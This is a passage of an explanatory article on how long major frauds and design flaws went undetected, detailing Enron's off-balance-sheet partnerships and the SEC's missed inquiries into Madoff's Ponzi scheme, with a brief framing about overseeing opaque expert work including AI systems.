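# How long major frauds and hidden design flaws went undetected, and what this shows about oversight

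## What counts as an undetected fraud or design flaw?

Frauds and design flaws can go undetected for years in organisations that employ people to look for them. Well-known examples include the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008 and the flight-control flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX. In each case, boards, auditors or regulators had the job of checking expert work that they did not fully understand. How long it takes somebody in authority to recognise such problems matters to anyone who depends on expert work, and lately to people who think about how to oversee AI systems.

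How long a fraud or design flaw went undetected depends on the kind of problem, which events mark the start and end of the delay, and, above all, who has to be unaware of the problem for it to count as undetected.

### Fraud, design flaw and concealed flaw

The international auditing standard *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. Intent separates fraud from error. A wrong figure in a company's accounts can look the same whether the act that produced it was deliberate or a mistake.

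Fraud is harder to detect than error because a deceiver can prepare for the check. If a bookkeeper pays a bill of £1,200 but types £2,100 into the ledger by mistake, the next reconciliation with the bank statement reveals the gap. If she instead pays £2,100 to herself and writes an invoice from a supplier who does not exist, the ledger, bank statement and invoice all agree. The IAASB warns auditors that procedures that work against error may fail against fraud, and it considers the risk of missing a fraud higher than the risk of missing an error. It considers the risk higher still when managers commit the fraud, since they can often alter the records or override the controls that would stop a junior employee.

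Most fraudsters do take this trouble. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) is a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners of 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Only 11% of the cases involved no concealment at all, and in 39% the fraudster had created false paper documents. (Investigators submitted these cases after the frauds had come to light, so the percentages describe concealment that eventually failed.)

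A design flaw can exist without any deception, and perhaps without anyone knowing about it. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission gives examples that distinguish it from a manufacturing defect. If a factory mistake lets full mains voltage reach the casing of an electric appliance, the appliance has a manufacturing defect, because it differs from its own design. A kite made of electrically conductive material, and long enough to tangle in a power line while still within reach of someone on the ground, has a design defect even if the factory followed the drawings exactly.

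An inspector who compares products with their drawings will find the appliance's defect but miss the kite's, because the kite matches its drawings. Finding the kite's flaw requires asking whether the drawings are right. That usually takes more knowledge, and it means thinking about things that aren't in the drawings, such as power lines. The designer may also have had a decent reason for using conductive material, which the Commission notes is part of what makes the kite beautiful.

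Not every danger is a flaw. A kitchen knife can injure its owner, but the Commission does not treat its sharpness as a defect, because a knife needs to be sharp to cut. The Commission considers the risk together with the product's usefulness, the need for it and the population exposed to it. Two competent people can therefore agree on the facts about a product but disagree about whether it has a flaw.

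A concealed flaw is a mixed case, in which people inside a firm know about a flaw and play it down to outsiders. It typically starts as an honest mistake. Later somebody understands it and keeps quiet or describes it as minor, and from then on the people checking the firm face deception as well as a bad design. US law is meant to ensure that the regulator learns of a defect as soon as the firm does. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2023), a firm must inform the agency immediately once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product contains a potentially hazardous defect, unless it knows that the agency already has adequate information. The firm may deny in the same report that the product is defective.

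An auditor or inspector might uncover a concealed flaw by asking the right employee the right question, because someone inside the firm already knows about it. Finding an unknown flaw takes a new test, a new idea or an accident.

### Overseers and opaque expert work

An overseer is a person or body with the duty and the power to check work and have it corrected. Boards, auditors and regulators all qualify, though their powers differ. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a manufacturer to notify the public of a substantial hazard and to repair the product, replace it or refund the price. An auditor reports on a company's accounts and has to provide only what the IAASB calls reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not certainty. The IAASB's standard on fraud places the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting it on the company's managers and board.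 The IAASB (2025) presented its revision of that standard as a response to global scrutiny of the auditor's role in detecting fraud.

A journalist, competitor or customer may know more about a fraud than any of these bodies, but they are not overseers because they cannot have it corrected.

Opaque expert work is work whose quality the overseer cannot judge directly because they lack the necessary knowledge or access. Suppose a couple want to remove a wall in their house, and a structural engineer gives them four pages of calculations for the size of the steel beam that will carry the floor above. They are paying for the work and can refuse it, but they cannot tell a correct calculation from one that halves the load by mistake. So they go by the engineer's licence, a friend's recommendation, the neatness of the pages and, later, the fact that the ceiling has not come down. All of these might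 look the same for some years if the beam were too small. Their neighbour, who is also an engineer, has the knowledge to find such a mistake in ten minutes, but she lacks access to the pages.

The couple could pay for a second opinion, which would help, but they would have to trust another calculation they cannot follow. Large institutions also rely on specialists. The IAASB requires the partner who leads an audit to make sure the team has the specialised skills and the time to deal with the risk of fraud, in effect conceding that an ordinary audit team may lack them. Opacity is therefore a matter of degree and depends on who is looking.

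### Undetected by whom?

Few hidden problems are unknown to everyone. A fraudster knows about the fraud, and often a colleague or supplier knows some of it. Even when nobody is hiding anything, the people who see the evidence may not be responsible for acting on it. A contributor to *Special Issue on Close Calls* (2010), a London School of Economics publication on near misses, suggests that undertakers can notice an unusual pattern of deaths sooner than government departments do. Whether such a pattern counts as undetected in the meantime depends on whose knowledge counts, the undertakers' or the department's.

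Regulators have had to settle a version of this question to decide when a firm "knew" something. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Imputed knowledge* (2014) treats a firm as having relevant information once it reaches an official or employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. The rule also treats the firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care to find out whether complaints were true. A firm can therefore legally know about a defect before any of its employees actually does. The rule was still in force in February 2026.

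That is a sensible way to assign blame to a firm, but oversight should be judged by what the overseer knew, since the overseer is the one who can have the problem corrected. The date when anyone first described the problem is also worth recording, because the delays before and after it tend to have different causes.

### Measuring the delay

Three dates are enough for most purposes. Onset is the date on which the fraud began or the flaw entered the product. The first specific warning is the first documented statement that names the actual problem, whether or not it reached the overseer. Recognition is the date on which an overseer able to act accepts that the problem exists. The time from onset to the first specific warning is the warning lag, the time from that warning to recognition is the response lag, and together they make up the whole delay:

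**detection lag = warning lag + response lag**

The words "documented" and "specific" guard against hindsight. After a collapse, people remember having had doubts, and any pessimistic memo in the files can look like a prediction. A letter stating that a company's largest customer does not exist would count because it names a problem, but a remark that the company's profits seem too good to be true would not.

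The sociologist Barry Turner, who studied how disasters develop, made a related distinction. In a passage reproduced in *Barry Turner*, a study of his work, he limits the "incubation" period before a disaster to chains of discrepant events that people fail to perceive or misperceive. If the only failure was a poor response to a warning people had recognised, he thought the result was more likely to be what one would call an accident. Events that nobody perceives lengthen the warning lag. Misperceived events are harder to classify, because someone may have written an accurate warning that its readers misunderstood, in which case the lost time belongs to the response lag.

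The date of recognition is probably the hardest to determine. An auditor who finds signs of fraud does not rule on whether fraud has occurred in the legal sense. When a firm reports a possible defect to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency's staff form a preliminary view, and if the matter goes to a formal hearing, the Commission makes the decision. Months can separate these steps. A problem counts as recognized when a body with the power to act stops treating it as an allegation.

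How long a flaw went undetected can vary widely depending on what counts as detection, as an invented case shows. On 1 March 2015, a company starts selling a stairlift whose brake depends on a spring that weakens in the cold, which nobody knows. On 1 September 2015, a customer with an unheated hallway complains that the chair jerks on the way down, and the company sends a fitter, who oils the rail. On 1 March 2016, one of the company's test engineers writes a memo saying that the spring loses tension at low temperatures and the brake may then fail to hold. Her manager files the memo and tells nobody outside the company. On 1 March 2021, after two customers have fallen, the safety regulator accepts that the design is faulty and orders the company to replace the springs.

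| Whose knowledge counts | Date | Time since onset |
|---|---|---|
| The company's, in law, if due care over the complaint would have led it to the spring | 1 September 2015 | 6 months |
| The test engineer's | 1 March 2016 | 1 year |
| The regulator's | 1 March 2021 | 6 years |

The detection lag is six years, made up of one year of warning lag and five of response lag. One newspaper could therefore correctly report that the company's own staff found the flaw within a year, and another that it went undetected for six. Better testing before the memo could have shortened the lag by a year at most, while sending the memo to the regulator might have shortened it by five. The flaw counts as unknown until the engineer writes her memo, and as concealed once her manager keeps the memo from the regulator.

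### Why one might want a base rate

A base rate is how often something happens across a class of cases, used as a starting estimate for a new one. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, but 70 of the last 100 such kitchens ran late. A sensible client starts from a 70% chance of delay, then adjusts for anything that sets this builder apart.

People who rely on a system that its overseers cannot fully understand would like to know how soon the overseers would notice a serious problem. Past cases can help them estimate this, which closer inspection cannot settle because the overseers do not understand the system well enough to tell by looking. The most useful figure would be a spread of times, such as the share of comparable problems that overseers recognised within one, five and ten years.

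Any rate depends on which cases are treated as comparable. The IAASB says fraud by managers is harder to detect than fraud by other employees, so a rate based on fraud by clerks would be misleading for chief executives, and neither group's rate would transfer easily to a flaw that nobody intended. Every count also omits cases that nobody has found, and ACFE accepts that the true extent of fraud may never be fully measurable.

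One reading of the record is that overseers mostly miss serious problems in work they cannot judge, and learn about them after the damage is done. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, gives this reading some support, arguing that most such disasters incubate over long periods while errors and warning events accumulate. The rival reading is that overseers mostly catch such problems in time, and the famous failures are famous because they are exceptions. A US National Academies account of a talk by the Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell has examples for both readings. In some of her cases people ignored early signs of an accident and catastrophes followed, while in others people recognised the signs and may have avoided disasters.

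That "may" is hard to remove, because a prevented disaster leaves no wreckage to investigate and nobody can be sure it would have happened. Choo's generalisation has a different limit as evidence here. It is based on disasters, where no one acted in time, so it is no guide to how many slow-growing problems somebody caught.

An overseer catches a flaw in time if they find it before it does serious harm, however long that takes. Six years is fast enough for a flaw that would first have hurt someone in the tenth year, but six months is too slow for one that kills in the third month. Judging whether a flaw was caught in time therefore also requires the date of the first serious harm in each case.

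## How did Enron's accounting pass its board, auditor and analysts?

Enron grew out of a 1985 merger of two gas pipeline companies. By the late 1990s it was a large energy trader based in Houston, with costly side ventures in water and telecommunications. *Fortune* magazine named it the most innovative company in America every year from 1997 to 2001. On 8 November 2001 Enron announced that its accounts had been wrong since 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. In *Enron, Fraud, and Securities Reform*, Kroger, who had worked on the case as a federal prosecutor, puts the losses at about 4,500 jobs in Houston and about $61 billion of investors' money.

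Much of the detail comes from Powers, Troubh and Winokur's *Report of Investigation* (2002), usually known as the Powers Report. All three sat on Enron's board. Powers and Troubh had joined after the events, while Winokur had chaired the board's finance committee and left the judgements about the board to the other two. The three could not compel anyone to testify, and several central figures refused to answer most of their questions.

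### Booking future profit on the first day

A company normally records the profit on a long contract year by year, as it delivers the goods. Under mark-to-market accounting, it records the contract at its estimated current value, so it books all the profit it expects from the contract at signing. If the estimate later changes, the company books the change as a gain or loss.

Suppose a trader agrees to supply a factory with gas for ten years at $5 million a year, and expects to buy the gas for $4 million a year. Ordinary accounting shows a profit of $1 million in each of the ten years. Under mark-to-market accounting, the trader adds up the ten expected profits, counting later ones for less because the money will take longer to arrive. At a discount rate of 8%, the trader books about $6.7 million at once, before the factory has paid for any gas.

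The trader will have little profit left to report from this contract next year, so it needs another one just as big to keep its profits level. The $6.7 million also depends heavily on the forecast cost of gas. If the trader expects to pay $3.9 million a year for gas instead of $4 million, 2.5% less, the first-day profit rises by 10%. An auditor who doubts the figure has to challenge a forecast of gas prices nine years from now.

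The method is much less contentious for shares that trade every day, but a company that uses it must report a loss if their price falls. Enron used it for its "merchant investments", which were stakes in other companies. In March 1998 it paid $10 million for shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron had recorded the gain but had agreed not to sell the shares before the end of 1999, so it was exposed to any fall in the price.

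### Chewco and the 3% rule

The second device kept debt out of Enron's accounts. A company normally has to include the debts of any business it controls in its own accounts, which accountants call consolidation. Under the rules of the time, it could leave out a special-purpose entity, meaning a company or partnership set up for a particular transaction, if an independent owner controlled the entity and had put up at least 3% of its capital, which had to stay at risk. The entity could borrow the rest, up to 97%.

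In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, formed an investment partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron left JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to move into a larger partnership and agreed to buy out its share of JEDI for $383 million. Unless another partner replaced CalPERS, Enron would have to consolidate JEDI. Enron's finance staff could not find an outside investor, so they created a partnership called Chewco. Its manager, Michael Kopper, was an Enron employee who reported to Andrew Fastow, soon to be the company's chief financial officer.

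Chewco raised its money from three places:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed | $240 million |
| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million |
| Equity | $11.5 million |

The equity was almost exactly 3% of the total, but Kopper had supplied only $125,000 of it. Barclays lent the remaining $11.4 million to two shell companies, under documents that let the bank call the money a loan while Enron called it equity. Powers and colleagues say that this practice was not unusual at the time. But Barclays also wanted security, and on 30 December 1997 JEDI wired $6.6 million to reserve accounts pledged to the bank. That left at most $4.9 million of the equity at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital.

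The rule was all or nothing, so a $6.6 million gap meant that Enron should have consolidated Chewco, and JEDI with it. That would have added $711 million to the debt Enron reported for 1997.

This mistake could be found without forecasting gas prices. In late October 2001, after press reports about Chewco, the board asked for a briefing. Staff found the papers on the reserve accounts in the files, and within about two weeks Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, agreed that Chewco had never qualified under the 3% rule. The flaw had lasted four years because no one with a reason to object had compared the letter about the cash with that rule.

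### LJM and the Raptors

In 1999 Fastow set up two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, to do business with Enron while he remained its chief financial officer. Among other dealings, Enron sold them interests in seven assets near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, and it later bought back five.

One of these sales combined the two accounting devices. LJM1 paid $11.3 million for a 13% stake in a Brazilian power project. Enron then took the position that it no longer controlled the project, which allowed it to mark part of a related gas contract to market and book $65 million of income in the second half of 1999. Although the project ran into serious technical and environmental problems, Enron bought the stake back for $14.4 million in August 2001.

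The partnerships also sold Enron what looked like insurance against falls in its merchant investments. An ordinary hedge of this kind pays an outsider to bear a possible loss. Enron tried a different kind with the Rhythms shares in 1999, and in 2000 it expanded the idea into four entities called the Raptors. The first worked like this:

1. LJM2 put in $30 million in cash, which counted as the outside equity. Enron put in its own shares, and rights to more of them, with a market value of about $537 million.
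2. Enron paid the Raptor $41 million for an option that would be worth something only if Enron's own share price fell. The two sides settled the option early, and the Raptor passed $41 million on to LJM2.
3. The Raptor promised to pay Enron for any fall in the value of certain investments, and in return would receive any rise.
4. When the investments fell, Enron booked what the Raptor owed it as a gain, which offset the loss.

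LJM2 had recovered its investment, plus $11 million, before the hedging began. After that, the Raptor could pay Enron mainly with Enron's own shares, so it gave Enron little protection against losses. The third Raptor also held shares in the same company whose share price it was supposed to insure, so a fall in that price would reduce its ability to pay.

For a while, the Raptors greatly improved Enron's reported results. Enron reported pre-tax earnings of about $1.5 billion for the five quarters to September 2001, excluding the final charge for closing the Raptors. Powers and colleagues calculate that without the Raptors it would have reported $429 million. In the last quarter of 2000, it would have reported a loss of $176 million instead of a profit of $286 million.

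Then Enron's shares and its investments lost value at the same time. By March 2001 the Raptors were $504 million short of what they owed. Enron supported them with more of its own stock and recorded a loss of only $36.6 million. It closed them in September, and on 16 October it announced an after-tax charge of $544 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity.

### What the board knew

The board knew about Fastow's conflict of interest from the start. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from holding a stake in a firm that did business with Enron, unless the chairman found that the arrangement would not harm the company. The directors ratified that finding for LJM1 in June 1999 and for LJM2 in October. They added safeguards, including a requirement that two senior officers approve every transaction. But both officers interpreted the job narrowly, and the board committees' annual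 reviews were brief.

The directors also heard about the first Raptor in some detail. Notes from the finance committee's meeting on 1 May 2000, apparently in the corporate secretary's hand, read, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility" (P&L is profit and loss). A hedge that transfers no economic risk isn't a hedge, so the central defect had come up before the Raptor covered any investments. A chart for the same meeting listed "accounting scrutiny" as the first risk and gave as the remedy that Enron's chief accounting officer and Andersen had reviewed the deal. The board approved the deal the next day.

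Other information never reached the directors. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had told the board as a whole about Kopper's role in Chewco, although Kopper was on the conference call at which a board committee approved Enron's guarantee. Management left the repurchases out of the lists of LJM deals it gave the board's committees. Fastow told directors in May 2000 that LJM2 expected a return of about 18%, then told his own investors in October that it would be 51%. Neither the third Raptor nor the rescue of March 2001 went to the board for approval.

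The directors' share of the blame is disputed. Powers and Troubh thought the directors had failed in their duties but had reasonably relied on Andersen. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff reviewed more than 350 boxes of documents, was harsher. According to Time's *Enron's Board Games*, it concluded that the board had "knowingly allowed" high-risk accounting, and a lawyer for the directors called its report "very unfair". The May 2000 notes support the subcommittee's view of the Raptors. The directors have a much better defence on Chewco, because the diagram they saw showed $11 million of equity and did not show where it came from.

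### What Andersen knew

Andersen had the expertise that the directors lacked. Its chief executive told Congress that the firm had reviewed Chewco in 1997 without learning of the cash in the reserve accounts. If so, someone hid the decisive fact from the auditor too. However, Andersen's papers show that it had traced payments from the distribution that supplied the cash.

Andersen has no such excuse for the Raptors. Its accountants helped design them and advised on them until they closed, for fees of about $1.3 million. The board treated Andersen's approval as an independent check on work Andersen had helped produce.

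Some of Andersen's staff had doubts. In December 2000 Enron used a temporary agreement among the four Raptors to avoid reporting a loss. In a memo dated that month, Andersen's local team wrote that it had consulted two partners in Chicago. An amended version, dated October 2001, adds that the partners had said the agreement was not a permissible way to avoid the loss. In February 2001 an internal e-mail raised concerns about how Enron was disclosing the LJM deals. A week later the partner in charge of the audit told the board's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the disclosures and would give the accounts a clean opinion.

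Andersen collapsed in 2002, an event that researchers later used to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden.

### What outsiders could see

Enron disclosed the LJM partnerships in footnotes to its quarterly and annual reports. The footnotes included a fair number of facts about the deals but did not make clear what the deals were for or how much Fastow stood to gain. Powers and colleagues found that this lack of clarity was partly deliberate. Enron also claimed in the footnotes that the terms were reasonable compared with deals between unrelated parties, apparently without any factual basis.

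Schwarcz argues in *Reexamining Enron's Regulatory Consequences* that the hedging deals were so complex that any disclosure would either have oversimplified them or been too difficult for ordinary investors to understand. That may be right about the mechanics of the Raptors. It is less convincing for the most important facts, which were simple to state: Enron was insuring itself with its own shares, and its chief financial officer was making millions from the arrangement.

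Professional analysts could at least have asked questions. At its peak, Enron's share price was 55 times its earnings, about four times the ratio for comparable firms. Kroger accuses Wall Street's analysts of repeating management's claims instead of examining the business, and blames conflicts of interest and weak incentives to do the work well. He says that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, did not review Enron's quarterly statements. The SEC asked Enron for information about the LJM deals only in October 2001, after Enron had announced the losses.

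The rating agencies also acted late. Enron's trading partners would deal with it on normal terms only while it had an investment-grade credit rating. Schwarcz recounts that Moody's put Enron's rating under review on 16 October 2001 and cut it to the lowest investment grade on 9 November. Moody's cut the rating below investment grade on 28 November, four days before Enron filed for bankruptcy.

### The warnings and the delay

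Some people outside Enron became suspicious from what it had published. In September 2000 Jonathan Weil reported in the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* that much of the profit at energy traders, including Enron, consisted of estimated gains that had not yet produced any cash. James Chanos, a fund manager who profits when share prices fall, read the article and began betting against Enron that November. He later told Congress that his firm had repeatedly read the footnotes on the related-party deals but could not work out how the deals affected the company. In March 2001 Bethany McLean asked in *Fortune* whether Enron was overpriced and noted that it was hard to say how the company made its money.

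These were good questions, but none of the three mentioned the missing equity in Chewco or the circular hedges in the Raptors, so none counts as a first specific warning.

Two Enron employees came closer to identifying the problem. On 1 September 2000 Stuart Zisman, an Enron lawyer, wrote that most of the investments going into the Raptors were bad, and that this might lead someone to think the company was "cooking" its books. He then told his superiors that he did not know whether staff were choosing only bad assets, and they took no further action. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president, wrote to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, that she feared Enron would implode in a wave of accounting scandals, and explained what was wrong with the Raptors. Lay had Enron's usual law firm look into her concerns, although it had worked on the deals. The firm advised against a wider inquiry.

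The delay differs from one device to another:

| Device | Onset | First specific warning | Recognition | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewco | November 1997 | Late October 2001 | 8 November 2001 | 4 years |
| Rhythms hedge | June 1999 | October 2001 | 8 November 2001 | 2 years 4 months |
| Raptors | April 2000 | September 2000 | February 2002 | 1 year 9 months |

The Raptors count as recognized only from the Powers Report, because Enron had closed them as a financial problem without conceding that the hedges were improper. The first warning was Zisman's memo or, if that is considered too tentative, Watkins's letter of August 2001. If the memo counts, most of the delay in recognizing the Raptors came after the first warning, whereas almost all of the delay for Chewco came before any warning.

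Enron's false accounting went undetected for four years, counted as one case from the first misstated accounts to the restatement. The restatement came 24 days before the bankruptcy and helped cause it, because lenders and trading partners had been relying on the false figures.

### Was it only risk-taking that went wrong?

Schwarcz thinks that hindsight has distorted the story. Enron could not sell its Rhythms shares, and no outsider would insure them at a sensible price. Its managers found an ingenious substitute, took legal advice, obtained an independent opinion that the price was fair, and got at least cautious approval from their auditor. They thought it very unlikely that Enron's shares, which had risen for a decade, would fall at the same time as its investments. When that happened the company failed, and people concluded that there must have been a fraud. (Schwarcz had been an expert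 witness for Enron's outside law firm, though he says his views are his own.)

If that were the whole story, the accounts should have been about right until the luck turned. Powers and colleagues give the restated figures for each year:

| Year | Net income first reported | Amount removed | Share removed | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | 27% | $711 million |
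| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | 19% | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | 28% | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | 10% | $628 million |

About four-fifths of the income that Enron later removed from its accounts came from 1997 to 1999, before its shares began to fall. Chewco failed the 3% equity test on the day the deal closed. The entity behind the Rhythms hedge started with about $84 million in assets against an obligation of $104 million. Schwarcz himself accepts in a footnote that Chewco lacked the required equity from the start and that employees had arranged the reserve accounts improperly.

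The failure of the hedges was also probably foreseeable. Vincent Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, told investigators that in early 2000 his team had put the chance of the Rhythms entity defaulting at 68%. In September 2000 Enron and LJM2 agreed on hedges for the first Raptor and dated them 3 August, the day on which one of the investments, Avici Systems, had reached its highest price ever. Avici's shares had since fallen from $162.50 to about $95, so the earlier date let Enron offset a loss of nearly $75 million that had already happened. The investigators found no direct evidence of why the parties had picked that day.

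Schwarcz's argument about the bankruptcy is stronger. Even after the restatement, Enron had earned about $2.2 billion over the four years, and it could have survived if its business had not depended on its credit rating. Some of the accounting questions were also hard to settle. Powers and colleagues found no clear answer on whether Fastow controlled the LJM partnerships in the sense the rules required.

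The investigators also could not establish why Chewco fell short of the 3% requirement. Enron had every reason to meet it, and a company of its size could easily have found another $6.6 million. The investigators could not tell whether the people who arranged the deal had been careless or had put their own interests first, so the oldest error in Enron's restated accounts may have been unintentional.

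## Why did five SEC inquiries miss the Madoff scheme?

Bernard Madoff sent his customers records of share trades that, according to prosecutors and investigators, never happened. Enron, by contrast, had misdescribed real deals in its accounts. Madoff's New York firm had a large and apparently genuine business trading shares for other brokers, and he also managed money for individuals and investment funds. On 11 December 2008 the SEC charged him with running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme. He pleaded guilty three months later, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

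The SEC looked into Bernard Madoff's business five times. The fullest account of those inquiries is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff’s Ponzi Scheme* (2009), also known as OIG-509. The Inspector General, David Kotz, was responsible for investigating the SEC from within, and his staff searched about 3.7 million e-mails and questioned 122 people. In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008 and had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but had never competently checked for a Ponzi scheme.

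### What Madoff claimed to do

A Ponzi scheme pays its existing investors with money from new ones. Suppose ten people each give a manager $1 million, and he reports a profit of 15% a year without investing anything. After five years their statements show a total of about $20 million, but the bank account still holds $10 million. If two of them leave, he pays them $4 million, which leaves him with $6 million when he owes the others $16 million. He can continue as long as new deposits keep up with withdrawals.

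Madoff called his strategy "split-strike conversion". He said he bought 30 to 35 large American stocks that together tracked the S&P 100 index, then sold call options and bought put options on the index. A call option pays its owner if the index rises above a set level, and a put option pays if it falls below one. With $100 of shares, for example, he might sell any gain above $105 and use the proceeds to insure against any fall below $95. If the market rose or fell by 20%, he would gain or lose only about $5. The strategy limits losses, but a fund that follows it should still lose money in most months when the market falls.

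Harry Markopolos worked for an investment firm that had sold a similar product for years. Its marketing department wanted to copy Madoff's results, and he concluded that nobody could. In files that he e-mailed to the SEC (2001), he compared Madoff's reported returns with the S&P 500 over the 87 months from January 1993:

| | Madoff | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual return | 15.6% | 19.6% |
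| Annual volatility (standard deviation) | 4.3% | 12.9% |
| Losing months | 3 | 26 |
| August 1998 | +0.3% | −14.6% |
| January 2000 | +2.7% | −5.1% |

Madoff's returns had a correlation of only 0.06 with the market, so they could hardly have come from gains in share prices. Dividends on the index were less than 1% a year, so the returns would have had to come mainly from the options.

### Were there enough options?

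One option contract covered $100 times the level of the index, which closed at 776.75 on 2 May 2000. Each contract therefore covered $77,675 of shares. Investors held 102,745 call contracts on the Chicago exchange that day, enough to cover about $8 billion of shares, and 122,731 put contracts, enough for about $9.5 billion. According to a marketing document for one of the funds that invested with Madoff, his calls and his puts each matched the full value of his shares. The share of the whole market he would have needed depended on how much money he managed, which outsiders could only guess:

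| Money in the strategy | Share of all calls | Share of all puts |
|---|---|---|
| $3 billion (Markopolos's low estimate) | 38% | 31% |
| $7 billion (his higher estimate) | 88% | 73% |
| $12 billion (journalists' estimate, March 2001) | 150% | 126% |

The trades were impossible on that exchange at $12 billion but would have fitted at $3 billion, so the arithmetic alone was not quite proof. Markopolos also argued that the options Madoff described move less than the index, so Madoff would have needed many more of them to offset the market's movements as completely as his returns implied. Markopolos's other argument was that traders would have noticed anyone who held a third of the market.

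Madoff could in principle have bought options privately from banks. Staff at another investment firm considered this in e-mails that the SEC came across in 2004, and thought it inconceivable that he could find anyone to take the other side. Jayanth Varma, a finance professor, notes that private trades on that scale would also have breached the limits banks place on their dealings with a single party. Markopolos asked the SEC to check directly with Madoff's trading partners.

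In his early submissions to the SEC, Harry Markopolos wrote that he had no hard evidence of fraud. He offered three possible explanations for Madoff's returns: Madoff was extraordinarily talented or lucky, the returns were real but came from something he was hiding, or the fund was a Ponzi scheme. By the 2005 version, Markopolos was calling a Ponzi scheme "highly likely" and listing about 30 warning signs.

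### Six complaints

Kotz counts the versions of Markopolos's analysis as one complaint.

| Received | Complaint | Inquiry that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | An investment company was offering "100%" safe investments, and all its money was with Madoff | Examination and investigation, 1992 |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Markopolos's analysis | Investigation, 2006, after the third version |
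| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff traded options in the volume he claimed | Examination, 2004 |
| April 2004 | Another firm's internal e-mails argued that he was misrepresenting his options trading | Examination, 2005 |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn over $5 million suspected a massive scheme | None of its own |
| December 2006, again in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" alleged that Madoff had mixed a rich client's money with his own firm's, and later that he kept two sets of records | None of its own |

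### The inquiries of 1992

In 1992 the SEC suspected that Avellino & Bienes, the investment company in the first complaint, was running a Ponzi scheme. The staff learned that Madoff made all the company's investment decisions and that he claimed to have gone years without a loss. They made sure the company's customers got their money back but did not investigate Madoff. Kotz points out that they seem not to have considered that Madoff might have repaid these customers with money from his other clients, as the operator of a Ponzi scheme would.

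The examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central depository that tracks which shares each American broker holds, but they got them from Madoff. Kotz thinks a request to DTC itself would very probably have exposed the fraud that year.

Frank DiPascali, a senior Madoff employee who had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, later testified that a colleague had invented share purchases and randomised the trading numbers for a fresh set of Avellino & Bienes statements (Carrier Management, 2013). Any check that relied on Madoff's own documents was therefore close to worthless.

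### The examinations of 2004 and 2005

SEC staff in Washington left the hedge fund manager's complaint untouched for more than six months. They opened an examination only after a separate tip that Madoff was front-running, or buying shares just ahead of his brokerage customers' large orders and profiting when those orders moved the price. They chose to look only for front-running because that was their area of expertise. This was probably their most damaging choice, because front-running involves real trades, so they took it for granted that Madoff was trading.

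Madoff often claimed that he only carried out orders for the funds, although his own paperwork gave him discretion over their accounts. The Washington examiners had a list of the funds but did not ask them about this. They also drafted a letter asking NASD, the brokers' own regulatory body, for data on his trades, but decided the data would take too long to review and never sent the letter. Their managers moved them to a project on mutual funds, and nobody finished the examination.

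The New York office conducted a nearly identical examination in 2005, after waiting eight months for an examiner who knew about options. Neither office knew about the other's work until Madoff mentioned it. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), which outside consultants prepared, reports that Madoff first said he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". When an examiner wondered who was selling him the options, Madoff said he had stopped using them after January 2004. This contradicted the complaint and two magazine articles from 2001, but the examiners did not ask the funds which version was true.

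Madoff also said that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened, and that Barclays cleared the trades for the London brokers. The New York office wrote to Barclays, which replied in May 2005 that Madoff had recently opened an account but had no recent transactions in it. It added that a British affiliate had a trading relationship with a Madoff company. Nobody contacted the affiliate. The official who received the reply assumed that the trades had gone through a foreign broker. The examiners working under him testified that he had not shown them the reply.

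Some examiners wanted to visit the funds. Their supervisor told them not to, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if the funds then withdrew their money from Madoff. In June an examiner concluded that Madoff was not front-running and noted that his timing was "excellent". They closed the examination without finding out how Madoff earned his returns, as the supervisor later admitted.

### The investigation of 2006

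Markopolos's third submission reached the enforcement staff in New York that autumn, and they asked the examiners for their opinion. On 10 November 2005, Peter Lamore e-mailed John Nee that talk of a Ponzi scheme had left him "a bit spooked" but that he felt much better after reading the analysis. He thought that Markopolos was speculating in the hope of a reward and lacked the examiners' detailed understanding of Madoff's operations. Nee agreed that, from what they had seen, a Ponzi scheme was unlikely (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005).

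The SEC's examiners had not seen any independent evidence that Madoff's trades existed. But an enforcement attorney later testified to the SEC that, soon after getting the case, she learned the examiners had looked at the same allegations and had not referred them to her division. This became a reason to doubt that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme, even though the examination had never tested for one. Madoff also told hesitant investors that the SEC had already examined him.

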